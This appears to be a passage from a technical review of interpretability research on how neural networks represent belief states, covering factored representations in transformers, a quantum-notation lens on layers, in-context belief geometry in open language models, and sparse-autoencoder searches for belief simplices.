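Real text reflects many things at once, such as its topic, tone and grammar. If a network tracked every combination of these, the number of dimensions it needed would grow exponentially with the number of things tracked. Suppose two independent sources have two hidden states each, and an observer gives the first state of one a probability of 0.9 and the first state of the other 0.7. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. Storing these directly takes three numbers, since they sum to 1, but the original two are enough to calculate all four.

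Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers use a joint or a factored representation. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in parallel and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not reveal their parts. Each process has a three-dimensional description, so a joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one would need only two per process, or ten in total. The theory also predicted that the five parts would occupy subspaces at right angles to one another.

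Capturing 95 per cent of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. The factored prediction was 10 and the joint prediction 135. Models with 480-dimensional vectors, which had room for the joint version, gave similar results. To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied that process while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped a little. Vanilla recurrent networks and LSTMs also tended towards the factored form, but less clearly as they got wider.

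This prediction could easily have failed, but properties of the softmax lead to almost the same number. When five processes are independent, the probability of a merged token is the product of five probabilities, so its logit can be a sum of five terms. A process with three outputs needs two numbers for its term and one with four outputs needs three, for a total of 12 across the five processes. An accurate network therefore needs only about 12 dimensions at its last layer, however it represents beliefs. The measured value rules out the joint representation but is too close to both 10 and 12 to favour belief geometry over this simpler explanation.

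A further experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the observer's beliefs about the five processes so that a factored representation loses information. The networks' activations still dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later if the noise was high. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. The networks may instead have learned the strongest patterns first, as deep linear networks do, and in this data those may have happened to be the separate processes.

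### Quantum notation that fits any layer

*QLENS* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses quantum mechanics to describe a transformer's layers. It starts with the Tuned Lens, an existing tool that converts the transformer's intermediate activations into output probabilities. It takes the square root of each probability and treats the list of square roots as a state vector, because their squares sum to 1 as a quantum state's do. It then describes each layer as a *unitary operator*, which for real numbers means a rotation or reflection that preserves length.

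Some such operator always exists. Suppose a layer changes the probabilities of two outputs from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. The state vector turns by 18.4 degrees, which either a rotation or a reflection could produce. The two can give very different results for other inputs. Probabilities of 1 and 0, for example, would become 0.9 and 0.1 under the rotation but 0.1 and 0.9 under the reflection. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many operators would fit, and choose reflections because they are simple to compute. They also need a new reflection for every input and can find it only after running the network, so the operators cannot predict what a layer will do.

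They applied the method to three one-layer transformers, which judged the sentiment of a sentence, recommended books and wrote children's stories. In the book model, the reflections for different inputs had an average similarity of about 0.99998, where 1 means identical. But for reflections in N dimensions, this measure equals

1 − 4(1 − s)/N

where s is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions of reflection. The book model has 185,136 possible outputs, so the similarity could not have been lower than 0.99998 even if the directions had nothing in common. The separately reported similarity of the layers' "Hamiltonians", the operators that represent energy in quantum mechanics, is just the average of s. It was about 0.002 for the attention layer.

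Both similarities were higher than in a random control, so the layers do change probabilities in somewhat consistent ways. But the direction of each reflection is the difference between the state vectors before and after the layer, scaled to length 1, so subtracting one vector from the other would show the same consistency. The square roots do affect the measured distances, but statisticians already use the resulting measure, called the Hellinger distance, to compare probability distributions. Gupta and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say they are not claiming an exact correspondence between transformers and quantum mechanics. None of their measurements depends on the quantum rewriting, so for now it is a redescription.

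### Belief states in large language models

The experiments on belief geometry described so far used small networks trained on artificial data. The processes in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could store it only in compressed form.

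In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without further training. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model. They used 40 of these processes and designed 30 themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. A language model had to infer the process from the prompt and track its hidden state. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

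Linear maps recovered the beliefs well, with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Maps fitted to shuffled or random beliefs did very poorly. Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the activations contained only next-token probabilities. In the processes where beliefs contain more information than those probabilities, the maps recovered extra information. In Mess3, where the two are equivalent, the maps recovered nothing extra, as the theory predicts.

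The researchers then intervened on the part of the activations that the maps had identified. Patching or steering it to a suitable belief left the models' predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The unrelated beliefs were valid points in the same space, so meaningless activations probably didn't cause the damage. Changing the represented belief therefore changes the prediction, which answers the what-if question that the 2024 study left open.

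The evidence has limits. Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, and their prompts, made of two or three repeated letters, were far from natural text. Some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B. A linear map could also recover the beliefs for one version of a process from activations on a prompt generated by another version, and did so better than the overlap between the two sets of beliefs would allow. The activations must therefore contain more general information about the sequence, perhaps a record of recent letters, from which a linear map can construct many different belief-like quantities.

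In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. Nobody knows the hidden states behind such text, so he grouped related autoencoder features and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. This produced 13 candidates. Features can form a triangle without representing a mixture of beliefs, so he tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Five candidates passed in at least one of two sets of samples, while three groups assembled at random failed in both.

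Steering the model gave less support. The best candidate appeared to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Moving its activations towards a chosen corner produced matching text with a score of 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. The candidate's advantage in prediction also held near the corners but not in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Two other candidates passed the prediction test in both regions, but Levinson could not use them for steering because a second language model could not reliably recognise the meanings assigned to their corners. He describes the findings as preliminary. To confirm them, researchers would need texts with known values for hidden variables such as grammatical person. They could then compare each point's position with the belief a good reader should hold.
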